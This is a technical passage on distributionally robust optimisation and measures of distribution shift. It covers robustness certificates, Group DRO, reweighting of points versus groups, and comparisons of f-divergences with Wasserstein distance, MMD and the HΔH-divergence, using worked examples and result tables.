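It may be easier to say what loss is acceptable than to choose α. In that case, Li and colleagues look for the smallest α at which the worst-case risk is still acceptable. The worst-case risk never rises as α grows, so a simple search finds this value, which they call a certificate of robustness. A small value means that even small sub-populations have an acceptable loss.

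Suppose the highest acceptable risk in the cow and camel example is 0.20. This table shows how the certificate depends on which features of a case the weights may use.

| The weights may depend on | Worst-case risk at α = 0.2 | Smallest acceptable α |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.12 | 0 |
| Animal | 0.13 | 0 |
| Background, with the shares of cows and camels fixed | 0.2125 | 0.22 |
| Animal and background | 0.225 | 0.25 |
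| Anything, including whether the model is wrong | 0.51 | 0.51 |

A certificate of 0.25 for animal and background means the risk stays at or below 0.20 as long as no group becomes more than four times as common. The actual shift made two groups five times as common, so the guarantee does not cover it. That shift kept the shares of cows and camels fixed, and it is the worst case at α = 0.2 among shifts that do so.

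The first two rows would have given false reassurance. Reweighting by background alone can't separate camels on grass, where the model does badly, from cows on grass, where it does well. The last row is too conservative, because it certifies only sub-populations that make up more than half of the data, although the model performs acceptably on many smaller ones.

If α must be chosen, Li and colleagues suggest using the share of a known group as a guide. For warfarin, they wanted good performance for patients aged 50 or over of every race, and the smallest such group made up 5% of the data. At that share, the squared error of the four types of model they compared was up to six times the average. The certificate requires choosing an acceptable loss instead of α, and the mathematics does not determine that choice.

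### A test on satellite images

Li and colleagues tested whether such an evaluation could help choose a model before the data changed. The models assigned satellite images to 62 categories of land use. They were trained on 76,863 images taken up to 2013, and the evaluation used another 11,483 from the same period. The attributes Z were the images' metadata, such as location, region and cloud cover. Each model's later performance was measured on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018.

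Three of the four models started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. These were a DenseNet with ordinary training, a DenseNet with a penalty on features that would need a different classifier in each domain (invariant risk minimisation, or IRM), and a DPN-68 network. The fourth, CLIP WiSE-FT, started from a network pretrained on 400 million pairs of images and text. All four were about 60% accurate on the earlier images.

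| Model | Loss up to 2013 | Loss 2016–2018 | Loss in Africa 2016–2018 | Accuracy in Africa 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 2.78 | 2.84 | 3.08 | 38% |
| DenseNet, ordinary training | 2.78 | 3.50 | 5.41 | 33% |
| DenseNet, IRM | 2.44 | 2.94 | 4.46 | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 3.55 | 5.61 | 31% |

The IRM model had the lowest average loss on the earlier images. CLIP WiSE-FT did best in the worst-case evaluation on the same images, and its lead widened as α shrank. CLIP WiSE-FT was also best on the later images, narrowly on average and by a wide margin in Africa, where every model did worst.

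This is good evidence that the evaluation can reveal a difference that averages hide, though it comes from only four models and one data set. The loss was cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. In Africa, the models differed much more in loss than in accuracy, so part of CLIP WiSE-FT's advantage may be that it was less confident when it was wrong. A change over several years is also not purely a change of mix, because the images within a region can change too.

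### The price of leaving groups unnamed

Weighting individual cases protects against many changes other than changes in the mix of sub-populations. In *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) calculate how large a KL ball must be to contain a given range of demographic shifts. If two groups are equally common in training and either could later make up 10% to 90% of the population, the radius must be at least 0.37. If one group starts at 20%, covering the same range requires a radius of 1.15.

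Balls of this size also contain distributions in which the features or labels within each group have changed for reasons unrelated to demographics. Taturyan and colleagues argue that these changes determine the worst case, so the bound gives little information about demographic shifts.

Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of cases in each of two equally common groups. Changing the groups' shares cannot alter its error rate. But a KL ball of radius 0.37 around the full data distribution contains a distribution on which the model is wrong on 32% of cases, because an adversary can give more weight to the errors. With a radius of 1.15, the error rate can reach 60%.

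Taturyan and colleagues instead consider only the distributions that result from changing the groups' shares. With two groups, these distributions form a line, and each is described by the first group's share. Sagawa and colleagues' group method searches the same line for the worst case. A KL limit can also be useful here if it applies to the group shares rather than the full distribution. A limit of 0.37 on the shares allows every demographic shift in the range, and the worst-case error rate of the model above stays at 5%.

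The narrower set gives no protection if the wrong groups are listed. Suppose the model's errors are concentrated among older patients, but the listed groups are men and women. An ageing population could then raise the error rate without changing the shares of men and women. The ball around the full distribution would cover a moderate change of that kind. Reweighting by age and sex together would also cover it, with a much lower worst-case risk, but only if someone already suspected that age matters.

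## Does training against the worst reweighting give more robust models?

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains a model to minimise its worst-case risk over a set of reweightings instead of its average loss. Whether this helps depends largely on what the weights attach to. Hu and colleagues proved that if every data point has its own weight and the goal is a low error rate, worst-case risk over an f-divergence ball ranks classifiers exactly as the ordinary error rate does, until the worst case reaches 1. DRO then has the same optimal classifier as empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

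### Weights on single data points

A classifier with error rate e has a loss of 1 on each error and 0 on each correct case. An adversary may choose any weights whose divergence is at most δ. It gains nothing by weighting two errors differently, because averaging the weights over all the errors, and separately over all the correct cases, leaves the reweighted error rate unchanged and, as when groups are merged, cannot raise the divergence. The data can therefore be treated as two groups, errors and correct cases, with shares e and 1 − e. The adversary raises the share of errors to the largest value Q that the limit allows, and Q depends on the classifier only through e.

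It remains to show that Q rises with e. Suppose Q is below 1 and a second classifier has a higher error rate e′. If e′ is at least Q, its worst case is above Q, because a positive δ always allows some shift. If e′ is between e and Q, then e′ = (1 − t)e + tQ for some t above zero. An f-divergence is convex in p as well as in q, since swapping the two gives another f-divergence. The divergence of Q from e′ is therefore at most (1 − t) times its divergence from e, which puts it below δ, so reweighting can still raise the second classifier's error rate above Q. Once a worst case reaches 1, it stays at 1 for every classifier with a higher error rate.

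In the cow and camel example, the classifier is wrong on 10.25% of the training cases, and its worst-case error rate under a KL limit of 0.5 is 50.0%. A rival that is wrong on 11% of every group has a worst-case error rate of 51.5%, so the worst-case criterion would reject it. Yet if the four groups were equally common, the rival would still be wrong on 11% of cases, while the original would be wrong on 21%. Hu and colleagues point out that using the worst-case error rate to choose a setting, such as the strength of regularisation, likewise selects the setting with the lowest ordinary error.

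Training uses a smooth substitute for the error rate, such as the logistic loss, because a small change in a model usually leaves the error rate itself unchanged. Two further theorems concern these substitutes.

One result assumes unlimited data, a smooth φ and a model that can represent any function. For the common surrogate losses, the robust model predicts the most likely class under the training distribution, at least for inputs that keep some weight in the worst case. Suppose it predicted "camel" for a kind of picture that more often shows a cow. The adversary must have given these camels enough extra weight to outweigh the cows. But the cows have the higher loss, so moving some weight back to them would raise the risk while making the weights more even. The adversary's choice was therefore not the worst one.

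The other theorem covers limited data and any differentiable model with a single output score. Ordinary training with a "steeper" loss could settle wherever worst-case training does. The worst-case weights never fall as the loss rises, so multiplying the slope of the original loss by these weights gives the slope of a steeper loss. For KL, the weight on case i is proportional to exp(ℓ_i/λ), where ℓ_i is its loss. Let m be the classifier's score for the correct answer, negative if the prediction is wrong. The logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−m)), and with λ = 1 its steeper version is exp(−m), the exponential loss, which statisticians have long used for ordinary classification.

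A steeper loss makes the model more sensitive to outliers. Under the logistic loss, a mislabelled case with m = −5 has about twice as much influence on the model as a borderline case with m = 0, and under the exponential loss it has 148 times as much. In regression, where people usually train and test with the same loss, the steeper loss can give real robustness, but Hu and colleagues warn that the sensitivity to outliers remains.

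I think point weights can sometimes help a rare group, despite these theorems. A model with limited flexibility has to make compromises, and a steeper loss changes them, sometimes for the better. Duchi and Namkoong's digit classifier, for example, made fewer errors on the rare typewritten digits. But such a gain isn't guaranteed, and recent evidence from tabular data is discouraging. Kim and colleagues adapted the pretrained model TabPFN with chi-squared weights on single cases. With equal weights, its accuracy on the worst group averaged 47.3% over five data sets. Every chi-squared setting they tried did worse, and accuracy fell to 37.1% as they let the weights grow.

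### Weights on whole groups

Hu and colleagues' remedy is to give every case in a group the same weight. As before, the worst-case weights rise exponentially with a group's risk under a limit on KL divergence, and linearly under a limit on Pearson divergence.

Each training step computes the average loss of every group, turns these averages into weights, and adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss with the weights held fixed. This adds negligible computation. The weights can be held fixed because, by Danskin's theorem, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the weighted loss at the weights that maximize it.

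The earlier proof no longer applies because the adversary can't single out the errors within a group. The rival classifier, with 11% errors everywhere, has a worst-case error of 11%, compared with about 22% for the original.

Hu and colleagues tested the method with linear classifiers on eight data sets, using δ = 0.5 and 50 random splits into training and test data. The groups were either the classes or sub-categories, which they created by merging several original classes. The table gives error rates in per cent for some of the KL results. "Points" and "groups" show what was weighted in training, and the worst case is always over group weights.

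| Data set and groups | Ordinary error: ERM | Points | Groups | Worst case: ERM | Points | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult, classes | 15.3 | 15.4 | 18.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| blood, classes | 22.4 | 26.7 | 33.4 | 62.3 | 53.5 | 36.7 |
| phishing, classes | 6.1 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| satimage, classes | 25.2 | 30.8 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |
| letter, sub-categories | 17.5 | 28.0 | 34.2 | 52.1 | 60.1 | 43.0 |
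| mnist, sub-categories | 13.3 | 13.7 | 17.3 | 22.6 | 23.2 | 19.9 |

Group weights lowered the worst-case error in eleven of the twelve comparisons, while point weights raised it in nine. But group weights also raised the ordinary error in eleven of the twelve, and nearly doubled it on "letter".

Whether group weighting is worth the higher error on the original mix depends on how far the mix will shift. On "adult", the group-weighted classifier's error hardly depends on the mix, while the ERM classifier's error rises linearly from 15.3% to 30.4% as the mix shifts from the original to the worst one for ERM. The two classifiers have equal error a little under a quarter of the way through that shift. ERM is the better choice for smaller shifts in that direction and for any shift in the opposite direction.

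The experiment confirms that the method achieves on held-out data what it optimises in training. It is weak evidence of how the method handles real shifts, because Hu and colleagues created the shift by reweighting the held-out data with the same divergence and δ as in training.

### Group DRO

Sagawa and colleagues' version for neural networks, Group DRO, removes the limit on the shift and allows any group weights at all. The worst mix then consists entirely of the riskiest group, so the method minimises the highest group risk. Jumping straight to that group at every step would make training erratic, so the weights q_k move gradually:

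1. Start with equal weights, q_k = 1/K.
2. Compute the current average loss L_k of each group.
3. Multiply each q_k by exp(ηL_k), where η is a small step size, and rescale the weights to sum to 1.
4. Adjust the model slightly to reduce the sum of q_k L_k, and return to step 2.

In the cow and camel example, with η = 1 and the group risks as losses, one update changes the weights from 25% each to 21%, 22%, 27% and 30%. If the model never improved, ten updates would put 69% of the weight on camels on grass. In practice the model improves on the heavily weighted group, so that group's loss falls until another group's is higher. The update in step 3 exactly solves the penalised KL problem, with the current weights in place of the training shares and a penalty of 1/η.

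Small groups need a correction, because a network can fit a few dozen examples closely and still do badly on new ones. Sagawa and colleagues add C/√n_k to the loss of a group with n_k examples. With C = 5, the value that Kim and colleagues use, a group of 100 has 0.5 added to its loss and a group of 10,000 has 0.05 added.

Without the limit, the objective no longer depends on each group's share of the training data, which is convenient if nobody can say how large a shift to expect. But if one group is so noisy that no model can get its error below 30%, the objective does not reward reducing the other groups' errors from 29% to 5%.

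Yang and colleagues (2023) compared 20 training methods on 12 data sets, training more than 10,000 models. The methods improved worst-group accuracy when the problem was spurious correlation or class imbalance, but not when an attribute was rare or missing in training. Most methods also relied on validation data with group labels to choose the final model. Choosing the model with the highest worst-class accuracy, which needs no group labels, worked surprisingly well.

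On the benchmark, worst-group accuracy also traded off against other metrics, such as precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly positive. Suppose, for example, that 500 of 10,000 patients are ill. One model finds 60% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy patients, so 300 of its 395 alarms are correct, a precision of 76%. A second model classifies 85% of each group correctly. Its worst-group accuracy is 25 points higher, but 1,425 of its 1,850 alarms are false, so its precision is only 23%. If each alarm leads to a biopsy, the second model may be worse.

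### Models that fit all their training data

A large network can fit every training example, which seems to remove the reason for reweighting. If the loss is zero on every example, it is also zero for every group and every reweighting of the groups. The worst-case objective is then the same for any two such networks, even if one of them fails on new cases from a rare group.

For linear models, the weights do not steer training towards a better model among those that fit. When a linear model with more parameters than examples starts with its parameters at zero and is trained with squared loss, each step adds some multiple of each training input to the parameters, so the parameters always remain a linear combination of the inputs. If no input is a linear combination of the others, exactly one such combination fits every example. Any weighting that drives all the losses to zero therefore reaches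 that same solution, even if the weights change during training, as in Group DRO.

With logistic loss, the training loss approaches zero without reaching it, so the effect of the weights fades instead of cancelling. Once a case's margin m is large, its loss is about exp(−m), and giving it a weight of 20 has the same effect as lowering m by log 20, or about 3.0. That matters when typical margins are around 2, but hardly at all when they have grown to 100. Weights should therefore make a difference early in training and little difference later.

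Sagawa and colleagues tested this by training networks on Waterbirds and on CelebA, where the task is to recognise celebrities' hair colour in photographs and the misleading attribute is gender. With a standard penalty on large parameters, the networks fitted essentially all the training data. A strong penalty prevented this. The figures are worst-group test accuracies in per cent.

| Data set and penalty | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
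|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| CelebA, standard | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong | 37.8 | 86.7 |

The CelebA results fit the argument. Group DRO gained nothing when the network fitted all the training data, and almost 50 points when a strong penalty prevented this. The penalty alone does not explain the gain, because it made ordinary training worse. But on Waterbirds, Group DRO gained 17 points even though both networks fitted the training data, so the result for linear models is only a tendency in deep networks. Stopping training early had much the same effect as the strong penalty, as expected given that the effect of the weights fades during training.

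Another workaround is to balance data the network has not already fitted. Deep feature reweighting, which Wang and colleagues describe, trains a network as usual, freezes everything except the last layer, and refits that layer on held-out data with equal numbers of examples from each group. This works when ordinary training has learned the useful features but combined them badly.

### Pretrained models and inferred groups

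Kim and colleagues' method DR-TFM (October 2026) infers groups and applies Group DRO to pretrained models for tabular data. TabPFN, one such model, compares a new case with the labelled training examples and gives each example an attention weight, with the weights summing to 1. The predicted probability of each answer is the total weight on examples with that answer. In the simulation where two common groups make up 90% of the training data and worst-group accuracy is near 31%, the model places only 23% of the weight for a typical rare-group case on examples from that case's own group.

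DR-TFM retrains only a small network that rescales this comparison, with 8,320 parameters, or 0.016% of the model. It infers groups by clustering the training cases of each class on TabPFN's internal representation, then runs the Group DRO update on the clusters. After this adaptation, 56% of the typical rare case's attention went to its own group.

The next table averages results over five data sets on income, bank marketing, credit default, online shopping and taxi rides. The evaluation groups were combinations of an attribute, such as sex, and the answer. Accuracies are in per cent.

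| Model and training | Group labels used | Mean over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary training | none | 72.1 | 44.7 |
| Small network, chi-squared DRO on points | none | 70.0 | 47.8 |
| Small network, Group DRO | true | 76.5 | 71.8 |
| TabPFN, unadapted | none | 73.8 | 47.9 |
| TabPFN, ordinary fine-tuning | none | 73.9 | 48.0 |
| TabPFN, DR-TFM | inferred | 79.3 | 72.6 |
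| TabPFN, DR-TFM | true | 79.3 | 73.7 |
| TabICL, balanced examples | true | 80.1 | 72.0 |

These results are strong evidence for using groups in training. A better pretrained model barely helped the worst group, while Group DRO added about 25 points to either kind of model, and inferred groups worked almost as well as true ones.

It is weaker evidence that the worst-case part of the training helps. TabICL, another pretrained model, has a worst-group accuracy of 47.5% on its own. Giving it a group-balanced selection of examples to compare with raised this to 72.0%, without retraining or an adversary. On census data from three American states, Group DRO did slightly better than balancing when training and test data came from the same state (78.0% against 76.1%) and about equally well when they came from different states. Much of the benefit of Group DRO may come from counting the groups more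 equally.

Two features of the comparison also favour DR-TFM. The mean in the table gives every group equal weight, so it does not show how much accuracy the method loses when the mix of groups stays as it was in training. Kim and colleagues also chose the final DR-TFM model by its accuracy on the worst inferred group, which is part of the robust method but not of ordinary fine-tuning, so some of the gain may come from this selection rule rather than the training objective.

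When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned all 53 million parameters, more than a thousand for every training case, Group DRO still raised worst-group accuracy from 48.0% to 69.0%. The small network gained a little more, from 47.3% to 72.6%. The weights can evidently help even a model with enough parameters to memorise the data, at least when researchers use validation data to choose which version of the model to keep.

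Using inferred groups can also lower worst-group accuracy. On the census data from Massachusetts, it fell from 77.0% to 70.9% with inferred groups but rose to 79.3% with true ones. With training in Massachusetts and testing in Michigan, it fell from 71.9% before adaptation to 66.4% with inferred groups but rose to 76.4% with true ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that the clusters did not match the groups in the evaluation. Someone without group labels would have no direct way to notice this.

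Wang and colleagues' ProME (August 2026) infers groups from the network while it is still training. It measures how much closer each example is to the average of its own class than to that of the other class, and splits the data at the median. The lower half tends to contain more of the examples for which the misleading attribute points to the wrong answer. ProME then penalises features that would need a different classifier in each half, refits the last layer of every saved version on group-balanced validation data, and keeps the best. Its average worst-group accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels. The earlier figures come from published papers with their own protocols, so the margin is approximate. ProME still needs group labels in the validation data. It also does not train against a worst reweighting, so its success supports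 the search for hidden groups more than it supports DRO.

### Outliers

Worst-case reweighting gives more weight to cases with high losses, and some of those cases are mistakes in the data. Suppose 1,000 training cases include 20 outliers with very high losses. Training against the worst tenth of the data then gives those outliers a fifth of the weight.

*Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) deals with this in two steps. For losses that are a sum over single cases, the method first discards the fraction ε of the data with the highest losses, then trains against the worst fraction α of what remains. With ε = 5% and α = 10%, it would discard 50 of the 1,000 cases and train on the worst 95 of the other 950. At least 30 of the discarded cases would be genuine. If a rare group has high losses, many of those 30 or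 more may belong to it, because the loss alone doesn't distinguish a rare patient from a typing error.

The paper applies the idea to survival models, which predict how long patients will live. It measures accuracy by the C-index, roughly the share of patient pairs that a model ranks correctly, so 0.5 is chance. In a simulation, 90% of the training cases came from one group, 8% from a second group in which one risk factor had the opposite effect, and 2% were outliers. The standard model had a C-index of about 0.55 on its worst group. With worst-case training, this C-index fluctuated widely without discarding, and discarding 5% stabilised it at around 0.70.

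The paper also reports tests on two medical data sets, with outliers created by reversing the predicted risks of a few high-risk patients. On METABRIC, a breast cancer data set, the worst-group C-index of linear models was 0.50 for the standard model, 0.57 for chi-squared DRO and 0.61 for the new method, with standard deviations of about 0.03 for the last two. Worst-case training therefore helped even without protection against outliers. On FLC, the figures were 0.618, 0.626 and 0.631, which do not differ clearly given standard deviations near 0.04. The new method's predicted survival probabilities were less accurate on both data sets. I think this is good evidence that discarding stabilises training when the outliers are extreme, but weak evidence that it generally helps patients in rare groups.

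### Choosing the training mix

If some groups are rare in training, one can also collect more examples of them. This adds new information about those groups, which upweighting existing examples does not. The usual target is equal shares, but Pan and colleagues (November 2026) argue that many unequal mixes do about as well and that moving straight towards equal shares is often not the quickest way to improve.

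Their theory assumes that each picture has a core feature and a misleading feature, both with normally distributed noise. They find the best linear classifier for a given training mix and calculate its accuracy on data in which four groups are equally common. Training on equal shares of the groups gives 92.1%. Of 117,649 mixes on a grid, a tenth give at least 91.8%. The theory also shows which small change in the mix would raise this accuracy fastest.

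The average over groups makes unequal mixes look safer than they are. Suppose the classifier adds τ times the misleading feature to the core feature, and its threshold treats the two classes alike. If both features are as informative as in Pan and colleagues' calculation, the accuracies are

Φ(√2 × (1 + τ)/√(1 + τ²)) and Φ(√2 × (1 − τ)/√(1 + τ²)),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. The first holds for groups in which the misleading feature points to the right answer, and the second for the others. Training on equal shares gives τ = 0 and 92.1% everywhere. With τ = 0.1, the accuracies are 93.9% and 89.7%. The average falls by only 0.3 points because the gain and the loss nearly cancel, but the worst group loses 2.4 points. Pan and colleagues optimise the average because it is smooth, and report that aiming at the worst group led to similar choices in their experiments.

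They then trained image and text models on 343 different mixes of each of four data sets. Many unequal mixes matched the equal one on average accuracy, and some beat it. In a further test, they started from three mixes and added and removed examples step by step. Their recommended direction improved accuracy fastest on every data set. They had picked these three mixes because the theory predicted a large advantage there, so the test shows that such cases exist but doesn't measure how common they are.

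In one unbalanced version of Waterbirds, repeating images from the rare groups until all groups had equal shares barely changed worst-group accuracy, at 37% against 38%. Repeating images is a form of reweighting, and a network that fits all its images may well ignore it. Resampling towards the mix that Pan and colleagues recommend gave 54%. They observe that this mix tends to keep more of the original images, so the number of distinct examples may explain part of the gain.

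The recommendation requires group labels and an estimate of how easily a model can detect each feature, and the calculations become much harder with more than two attributes. Within those limits, the work supports spending a labelling budget on chosen groups. Pan and colleagues report that combining their allocation with Group DRO improved performance further.

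## How do other measures of shift size compare?

An f-divergence compares how common each group is before and after a shift, and ignores what the groups contain. Many alternatives start from the contents. They fix a set F of functions, each of which assigns a number to every case, and take the largest change that the shift makes to the average of any one of them:

D_F = largest value, over f in F, of abs(average of f in use − average of f in training).

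D_F is an integral probability metric. If F contains every function with values between 0 and 1, D_F is the total variation distance. Removing functions from F can lower D_F but never raise it, because the remaining functions may not detect some changes.

If the model's loss is B times some function in F, the shift changes the model's risk by at most B × D_F. A small F therefore gives tight bounds, but only for the few losses it covers.

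Under the mixture model, the average of f changes by the sum of (q_k − p_k) × (average of f in group k). That is linear in q for each f, so the largest absolute value is convex in q. With two groups,

D_F = abs(q_1 − p_1) × (D_F between the two groups).

Only differences between shares matter here, not ratios, so none of these measures has the sensitivity to rare groups that KL and chi-squared have.

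### Wasserstein distance

Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. Let d_ij be the distance between groups i and j, and γ_ij the amount of probability moved from i to j. We choose the γ_ij to minimise the sum of d_ij γ_ij, subject to the total moved from each group equalling its old share and the total moved to each group equalling its new share. Wasserstein distance equals D_F when F consists of the functions that change by at most 1 per unit of distance.

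If 0.2 of the data moves between two groups a distance d apart, and all members of a group are identical, total variation is 0.2 whatever d is, and Wasserstein distance is 0.2d. For example, moving a tenth of the patients from their sixties to either their seventies or the under-ten band gives a total variation of 0.1, but the Wasserstein distance is about 1 year for the first move and about 6 years for the second.

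If every case in the data sits at one point and that point moves by 0.01, the Wasserstein distance is 0.01. The KL divergence is infinite, because the new point had no probability in training, and total variation is 1, its maximum.

Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, give a less artificial example. A poor camera loses some contrast, so the histogram of grey levels in its picture is a squeezed version of the true one. They compare the camera's histogram with the true one and with that of a picture too dark to make out. Measured from the camera's histogram, KL is 5.05 for the true picture and 2.33 for the dark one, so any KL ball that contains the true picture also contains the dark one. The Wasserstein distances are 30.7 and 84.0 grey levels, which correctly places the true picture closer. They chose the example to show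 this difference, but the cause is general, because KL compares each grey level only with itself and ignores which levels are neighbours.

The adversary also behaves differently. Gao and Kleywegt prove that the worst-case risk within Wasserstein distance θ is the smallest value, over prices λ ≥ 0, of

λθ + average over training cases z of [largest value over z′ of loss(z′) − λ × distance(z, z′)].

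Under a Wasserstein distance, the worst-case shift keeps each training case's weight and moves the case to the point where the added loss most exceeds the penalty for moving it there. If a worst-case distribution exists, there is one in which at most one case is split between two points and all the others move whole. Under an f-divergence such as KL, the shift changes the weights of the cases without moving them.

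The guarantee requires a loss that changes gradually. If the loss rises by at most L per unit of distance, the risk rises by at most L times the Wasserstein distance. The error rate has no such limit, since it jumps at the decision boundary. Suppose 10% of all cases are classified correctly but lie within 0.01 of the boundary. A shift with a Wasserstein distance of about 0.001 can move them all across it and raise the error rate by ten percentage points.

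The size of the shift also depends on the chosen distance between pictures. In the cow and camel example, suppose two pictures are b apart if they differ only in background, a apart if they differ only in animal, and a + b apart if they differ in both. If b is smaller than a, the plan with the least total distance moves 20 points from cows on grass to cows on sand and 20 from camels on sand to camels on grass. If a is smaller, it changes the animals instead of the backgrounds. The size of the shift is 0.4 times the smaller of a and b. Pixel-by-pixel distance would probably make b large, because the background fills most of the picture.

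### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) replaces distance with a similarity score k(x, x′), called a kernel. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Distributionally Robust Nonlinear Chance-Constrained Optimization with Finite-Sample Guarantee* (2022) expands it, as that paper notes, into average similarities. The sum belongs to the squared MMD:

MMD² = (average similarity within the training data) + (average similarity within the data in use) − 2 × (average similarity between the two).

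The maximum mean discrepancy is also an integral probability metric, as *Distributionally Robust Optimal and Safe Control of Stochastic Systems* (2023) explains. The set of functions it uses, F, contains those with norm (length) at most 1 in a space built from the kernel. A function's norm reflects how sharply it varies.

Let M_jk be the average similarity between a case from group j and an independent case from group k. Averages over a mixture are weighted sums of averages over its groups, a linearity that *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) also relies on. Substituting the shares p and q into the formula gives

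MMD² = sum over all j and k of (q_j − p_j)(q_k − p_k) M_jk.

MMD² is a quadratic form in q − p and the square of a length, so it can't be negative, and both MMD² and MMD are convex in the weights. The matrix M holds the information about what the groups contain. If two groups have the same distribution, moving weight between them has size zero.

With the common Gaussian kernel exp(−d²/2), moving 0.2 of the data between two point-like groups gives an MMD of 0.02 at a distance of 0.1, 0.18 at a distance of 1, and 0.28 at a distance of 10. MMD behaves like Wasserstein distance for short moves but levels off for long ones, because the kernel is close to zero for any two distant cases.

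With a poor kernel, the MMD can be zero even when there is a shift. Suppose the kernel gives two pictures 1 if they show the same animal, plus 1 if they have the same background. The MMD of the cow and camel shift is then exactly zero, because the overall frequencies of the animals and backgrounds don't change. A kernel that equals 1 for pictures from the same group and 0 otherwise gives an MMD of 0.40, which is the Euclidean distance between the two lists of group shares.

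If the loss has length B in the kernel's space, the risk changes by at most B × MMD. Staib and Jegelka (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Generalization in Kernel Methods*, show that training against an MMD ball is roughly the same as penalising this length, a standard form of regularisation. But *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* points out that the length is infinite for any unbounded loss when the kernel is bounded. It is also infinite for the error rate with a Gaussian kernel, whose space contains only smooth functions. Zhu and Diehl (2020), in *Kernel Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use the same kind of space to build a wider family of sets, including ones that limit only the moments of a distribution.

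### The HΔH-divergence

In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) object to total variation for two reasons. Nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and it covers changes in probability on every set of inputs, however intricate. A developer who will only use classifiers from some class H needs to know about changes on far fewer sets.

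They therefore consider the sets of inputs on which two classifiers from H disagree. The HΔH-divergence is twice the largest change in the probability of such a set, and half of it is a D_F. For error rates they prove that any classifier h in H satisfies

error in use ≤ training error + ½ × (HΔH-divergence) + λ,

with both errors taken over full distributions. Here λ is the sum of the two errors of the classifier h* in H that does best on the two distributions together. The proof starts in the new data, where h can be wrong only if h* is wrong or h disagrees with h*. The shift changes the rate of disagreement by at most half the divergence. In the training data, the two classifiers can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding up the pieces gives the bound.

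The divergence needs only unlabelled inputs, so λ has to account for everything that concerns the answers. If every answer flips while the inputs stay the same, the divergence is zero and λ is 1, and the flip can't be detected from unlabelled data.

*Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (Poudel, 2026) applies the bound to group weights. With two groups, the harm from a given change in shares depends only on the gap between the group risks. That gap is at most the groups' λ plus half the HΔH-divergence between them. The groups were calm and crisis periods in a test on 25 years of global stock indices. A penalty computed from the crisis share that followed had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the actual change in performance. A penalty computed from training data alone, which could show how different a crisis looked but not when the next would come, had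 no significant correlation.

Poudel estimates the divergence by training classifiers from H to tell the groups apart. This can underestimate it, because the set that separates the groups may be one on which two classifiers disagree, and a single classifier in H may not be able to pick out that set. Suppose one group has half its cases at −1 and half at 1, the other has all its cases at 0, and H contains single thresholds. With the groups weighted equally, the best threshold is right 75% of the time, which gives an estimate of 0.5 for half the divergence. But two thresholds on either side of 0 disagree only on the cases at 0, which separates the groups perfectly, so the true value of half the divergence is 1.

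### Discrepancy

*Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) extends the HΔH-divergence to other losses, such as squared error. Its measure, the discrepancy, is based on the average loss of one model when another model's predictions are treated as the right answers. The discrepancy is the largest change in this loss between the two distributions, over all pairs of models in H. For error rates, it is half the HΔH-divergence.

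Discrepancy can be zero for two different distributions. For example, suppose each model predicts a slope times x, and the loss is squared error. The average loss between two such models depends on the data only through the average of x², so data split equally between −1 and 1 has zero discrepancy from a standard normal distribution. Now suppose the right answer is x², which none of these models can match. The best slope is 0 for both distributions, but its average squared error is 1 on the two-point data and 3 on the normal data. Kuhn and colleagues similarly object that sets of distributions defined by their moments can contain very different distributions.

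Mansour and colleagues also prove a bound on the error in use that can be tighter than the earlier one. If H contains only one classifier, and it is wrong on 10% of cases both before and after a shift, the earlier bound gives 30% and theirs gives 10%. Their bound includes the best achievable error in use, which is unknown without labels.

When labels from actual use are available, a simpler measure is the labelled discrepancy, the largest change in risk for any model in H. It bounds the change for each model without a λ. *Theory and Algorithm for Batch Distribution Drift Problems* (Awasthi, Cortes and Mohri, 2023) uses it to decide how much weight old data should get when a model must predict for a new period. The paper's bound favours periods with a low discrepancy from the new one, but discourages putting nearly all the weight on a few examples.

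If the class H contains only the model in question, the labelled discrepancy equals that model's actual change in risk, but it gives no information about any other model. In the cow and camel example, the discrepancy is then 0.11, while total variation is 0.40.

Recent methods are slightly less extreme. They fix the classifier and search for another that agrees with it on the training data but disagrees with it as much as possible on the new inputs. The disagreement gives an estimated bound on the error. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) adds a classifier that estimates where the two sets of inputs overlap, and reports better predictions of performance on a wide range of benchmarks. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2026) argues that this whole class of bounds rarely guarantees high accuracy on the new data. It instead assumes that some unknown projection of the features unites the old and new distributions.

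### Tailored divergences

f-divergences can be restricted in the same way. For chi-squared, the result of Kuhn and colleagues on how far a shift can move an average gives

chi-squared = largest value, over functions g, of (change in the average of g)² / (variance of g in training).

*Tailored Overlap for Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Bruns-Smith, D'Amour and colleagues, 2022) proposes searching only a class of functions that suits the problem. The method is intended for transfer between distributions that do not overlap, where the ordinary value is infinite.

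Suppose the patients in the training data all have even ages, with a standard deviation of 20 years, and the same patients come back a year later. Every age is now odd, so chi-squared is infinite. If we consider only linear functions of age, the tailored value is (1/20)² = 0.0025, so a loss that is linear in age can change by at most a twentieth of its standard deviation. A loss that depends on whether the age is odd could change completely, and the tailored value would not reflect this.

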